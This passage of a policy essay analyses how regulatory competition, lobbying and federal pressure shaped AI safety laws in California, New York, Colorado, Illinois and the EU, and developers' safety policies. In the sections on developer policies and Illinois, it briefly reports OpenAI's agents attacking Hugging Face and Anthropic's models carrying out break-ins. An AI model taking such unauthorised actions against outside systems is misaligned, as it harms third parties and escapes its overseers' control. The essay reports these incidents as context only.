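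The outside evaluation provision stayed in the bill for about two months. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that amendments removed it in early September. The final text also cut the fine for catastrophic incidents from $10 million to $1 million, and now required companies to report stolen code only if the theft led to physical harm, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*. LegiScan's *CA SB53* shows that the Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7 on 12 September and the Senate accepted the changes 29 to 8 the next day.

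There is good evidence that lobbying shaped these amendments. Before the September changes, Meta had launched one political spending group, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman had backed another. Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties with AI Bill* says that legislators replaced detailed disclosures with more general ones partly at the industry's request. The evidence that competition between states shaped the amendments is much weaker. No other state had a frontier AI law in force, and no developer is known to have threatened to leave over the evaluation clause. Compliance costs also can't explain the lower fine, because a company that obeys the law pays no fine, whatever the amount.

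Competition between companies may have helped SB 53 pass. Senator Scott Wiener's office said the bill would turn developers' voluntary commitments into law "to establish a level playing field". Anthropic endorsed it days before it passed, but trade groups whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta opposed it. Meta called the law "a positive step" after Governor Newsom signed it, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

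### New York adopts California's text

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill than California's. The table compares the main changes in the two states. New York's earlier text is taken from A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

| | **Earlier text** | **Final law** |
|---|---|---|
| **California: shutdown** | SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut a model down | No such duty |
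| **California: outside evaluation** | Compulsory in SB 53 as amended in July 2025 | Optional, with disclosure of how far outsiders took part |
| **California: maximum fine** | $10 million in a draft of SB 53 | $1 million |
| **New York: dangerous models** | Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| **New York: maximum fine** | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
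| **New York: deaths or serious injuries that count as catastrophic** | 100 or more | More than 50 |

Some of New York's changes made the law stricter. The lower casualty threshold means it covers more dangers, and the final law created an office that can write further regulations and charge large developers for its costs, according to Davis Polk.

California influenced New York's law mainly as a source of wording. Governor Kathy Hochul and legislative leaders used California's law as their framework. New York had little reason to fear that developers would escape its original bill by moving to California, because the bill covered any model deployed in New York.

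An early version of New York's bill protected employees who report dangers, but the final law does not. Copying California's law doesn't explain this cut, because California's law includes such protections. CSIS describes them as cheap and highly effective, so cost is also an unlikely reason for removing them.

Federal pressure is another possible cause. Hochul signed the first version on 19 December 2025, on condition that legislators amend it. Eight days earlier, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. The timing suggests that a law close to California's may have seemed safer, but she still signed one that the order might target.

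### Colorado repeals its impact assessments

Colorado's 2024 law covered AI used for important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, rather than frontier models as such. It required organisations using these systems to complete yearly impact assessments, much as Canada's directive requires departments to assess their software. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 with reservations. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) says he warned that the law created a complex set of duties and could contribute to a patchwork of state laws that hampered innovation and competition.

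Colorado legislators failed to agree on amendments to the state's AI law in 2025 and postponed it to 30 June 2026. Governor Polis signed a replacement, SB 189, on 14 May 2026. SB 189 removed the impact assessments, the compulsory risk management programmes and the duty to take reasonable care against discrimination (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026, *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*).

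The new law relies on rights for individuals. An organisation must tell people when it uses an automated system in an important decision. Someone who receives an unfavourable decision can correct false personal data and ask for a human to reconsider the case, where this is commercially reasonable. In some ways the new law covers more technology than the old one, because it includes simple automated checks that the earlier definition of AI left out. But a rejected job applicant can use these rights only after the rejection, whereas an impact assessment might have found a fault in the system before the employer used it.

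Colorado provides the clearest evidence of competition between states, because its leaders openly discussed losing employers. The Sum & Substance's *Polis immediately signs regulatory-review, artificial-intelligence bills into law* (2026) quotes Polis on "lowering the cost of doing business in Colorado". It also cites a study for the state's Chamber of Commerce, which found that 98 major employers had moved or expanded elsewhere since 2019 because of regulation, taking more than 13,000 jobs. These figures show what arguments legislators were hearing, but not that impact assessments drove anyone away, because the study concerned regulation in general and the AI law never took effect.

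The federal government also pressed Colorado. Trump's December 2025 order criticised the law by name. Elon Musk's xAI sued to overturn it in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined on xAI's side. But the lawsuit came too late to produce the new text. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026), Polis had set up a working group in October 2025, before the federal order. The group published its proposal in mid-March, and the legislature adopted it almost word for word.

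Cost and politics within the state mattered too. School districts and technology companies had both complained about the burden. Consumer and disability groups took part in the negotiations, and the two chambers passed the compromise by a combined 91 votes to 7. A threat from another state may have started the negotiations, but it can't explain why so many groups accepted the compromise.

Colorado's replacement AI law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), the attorney general was still writing its detailed rules in October 2026, and a federal court, at the joint request of both sides in the lawsuit, had temporarily barred the attorney general from enforcing it.

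### The European delay

The EU had planned to apply most of its duties on high-risk AI from 2 August 2026. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also tightened the law by banning AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

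When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it explained that the technical standards companies needed were late. It also presented the package as part of a wider effort to make European business more competitive. That effort followed a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, who warned that Europe was falling behind the United States and China. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act for similar reasons.

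The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on frontier models, and the Commission gained its power to enforce them in August 2026 as planned. Delaying the high-risk duties but not the frontier duties could reflect a wish to help European companies, since high-risk duties affect many firms across Europe while frontier duties fall mainly on a few American developers. It is equally consistent with the Commission's practical explanation, because frontier developers already had the Code of Practice to follow. The evidence therefore links the delay to foreign competition in general, but not to any particular rule or threat from a rival country.

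### Federal pressure on the states

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Trump then acted without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws and barred states with "onerous" laws from part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override conflicting parts of laws like Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's reply that neither the president nor the commission can override state law.

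White House pressure seems to have stopped a Utah bill without a lawsuit. HB 286 used the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law and would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later defeated a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, so his voters do not seem to have minded the dispute. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

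The administration's main stated reason for opposing state laws is the race with China, according to CSIS. But in June 2026 the administration imposed export controls that led Anthropic to shut off two models for everyone. Fear of a foreign rival can evidently lead to restrictions as well as deregulation, so it doesn't fully explain the opposition to state laws.

Technology companies have a more direct interest in a single national rule. Their trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it gives little idea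 of what rules on frontier AI cost.

Congress again considered overriding state AI laws in 2026. A House draft from June proposed a three-year override (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states soon wrote to oppose it. Fiefia, who signed the letter, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). In July two of the draft's sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers.

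In November Trahan proposed a different rule, under which federal law would set a minimum and states could go further. If Congress required an audit every two years as a minimum, Illinois could keep its yearly audit, which it would lose if the federal requirement were a maximum. Developers in states without an audit rule would need an audit every two years. A federal minimum would prevent states from competing by offering weaker rules, but it wouldn't give companies the single rule they want.

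Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress, which helps explain the timing. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan had not published the full text by the end of November.

### Developers write their rivals into their policies

In April 2025, OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, so that it could lower its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm the release, publicly acknowledge the change and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer, to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

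OpenAI reasoned that its safeguards achieve less once people can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose a rival's unprotected model already enables ten attacks a year, and removing OpenAI's filter would raise the total to 10.5. The filter then prevents half an attack a year, though it might have prevented five if OpenAI's model were the only one available. This reasoning is weak because several developers can each make a small cut to their safeguards and together add a lot of risk. OpenAI's promise to keep stronger safeguards than the rival doesn't help much if the rival has almost none.

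OpenAI is not known to have used the clause. The clause may not last, because after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic went further in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. In earlier versions, the company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more dangerous model. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company replaced the pledge with published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

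Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral promises made little sense while competitors kept advancing. The company's other reasons were that its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that a single company could not meet some of the strictest security requirements without government help, and that governments had been slower to regulate than it had hoped.

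The evidence of competition's influence is stronger here than for any of the state laws, because both companies made their rules depend on what rivals do. But this evidence comes from written policies, which may not predict how the companies behave. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 even though its rivals were still releasing models.

### Illinois and the calls for stricter rules

Illinois kept its compulsory audit, although similar clauses had failed in California and New York. Unlike California in 2024, Illinois had the advantage of adding one new duty to a framework that large developers already had to follow. Concern about Anthropic's Mythos model, which had alarmed federal officials in the spring, may also have helped, but no direct evidence ties it to the audit. The accidents of July 2026 can't explain the audit's survival, because the governor signed the law on 6 July,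 five days before OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models only at the end of that month.

The developers themselves called for rules and coordination after the accidents. On 9 September, OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Two weeks earlier, OpenAI and outside investigators had published their reports on the Hugging Face attack. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic and proposed that companies coordinate on the pace of progress and that countries cooperate. AI company employees also made an appeal in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier".

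Calls for a common rule began long before these accidents. CSIS notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, and Anthropic's Jack Clark said in 2025 that federal standards were essential to avoid a patchwork of state laws. The accidents probably affected the timing of OpenAI's appeal, but the company already faced laws in several states, which gave it a separate reason to ask for national rules.

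A wish for uniformity is a weaker explanation for Amodei's promise to admit evaluators, since Anthropic made the promise alone and before any law required its rivals to do the same. It also poorly explains the employees' letter, because employees gain little from having one set of compliance documents instead of several.

The same incentives can produce both Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge and Amodei's call for coordination seven months later. Suppose a company that slows down loses 2 if its rivals also slow down and 10 if they don't. It values the added safety at 5 when everyone slows down but only 1 when it acts alone, because its rivals' models remain as dangerous as before. Slowing down alone leaves it 9 worse off (1 − 10), while slowing down together leaves it 3 better off (5 − 2). A company in this position would avoid a unilateral promise and campaign for a rule that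 binds everyone.

But coordination is hard to arrange. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with Amodei about pacing frontier AI development, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

Voters gave politicians another reason to act. In an NBC exit poll after the November elections, more than half said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidates. The question combined two issues, so some of these voters may have cared more about data centres in their area than about dangerous models.

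Developers' responses to Trahan's proposal for a federal minimum could show which motive matters more to them. A company that mainly wants a single national rule would gain little from the proposal, because stricter state laws would remain in force. Support from OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore be better evidence that they want strict rules than their general appeals in September.

### How the record compares with the bargaining argument

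If the bargaining argument is right, pressure is greatest where clients can easily switch. A developer's own promise should therefore face more pressure than a law that covers everyone who sells in a market, because customers can buy from a competitor while the developer pauses. The record fits this prediction fairly well. OpenAI and Anthropic both named competitors as a reason to relax their safeguards, but none of the three states' frontier laws lets a duty lapse because another state or country is more lenient.

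New York weakened its frontier AI bill to roughly California's level, and Illinois went further than California, so the states have not raced to the bottom. This is closer to the prediction that states converge on a moderate text, although Illinois shows that states can also build stricter rules on a common text.

Fear of losing jobs may explain some of the differences between states. California and Colorado, where politicians talked most about employers and investment, dropped major duties, while Illinois, which has no leading developer, kept its audit. New York fits less well, since it weakened its bill despite having much less of the industry than California. Three frontier laws and one law on automated decisions are also too few to separate this effect from party politics or the skill of particular legislators.

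Legislators mostly kept duties that large developers already followed and removed bans, liability and compulsory evaluation, which would have cost companies more or limited their choices. Competition could produce this pattern, but so could lobbying by companies that do not plan to move. New York's cuts to fines and whistleblower protection suggest lobbying, because neither saves a law-abiding company much money.

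Governments weakened several of these rules after adopting them but before they were due to take effect. Colorado dropped its assessments during a two-year wait, New York rewrote its law three months after the governor first signed it, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties in the final week. The Illinois audit starts in January 2028, almost 18 months after the governor signed the law, so its opponents still have time to seek a delay or an amendment.
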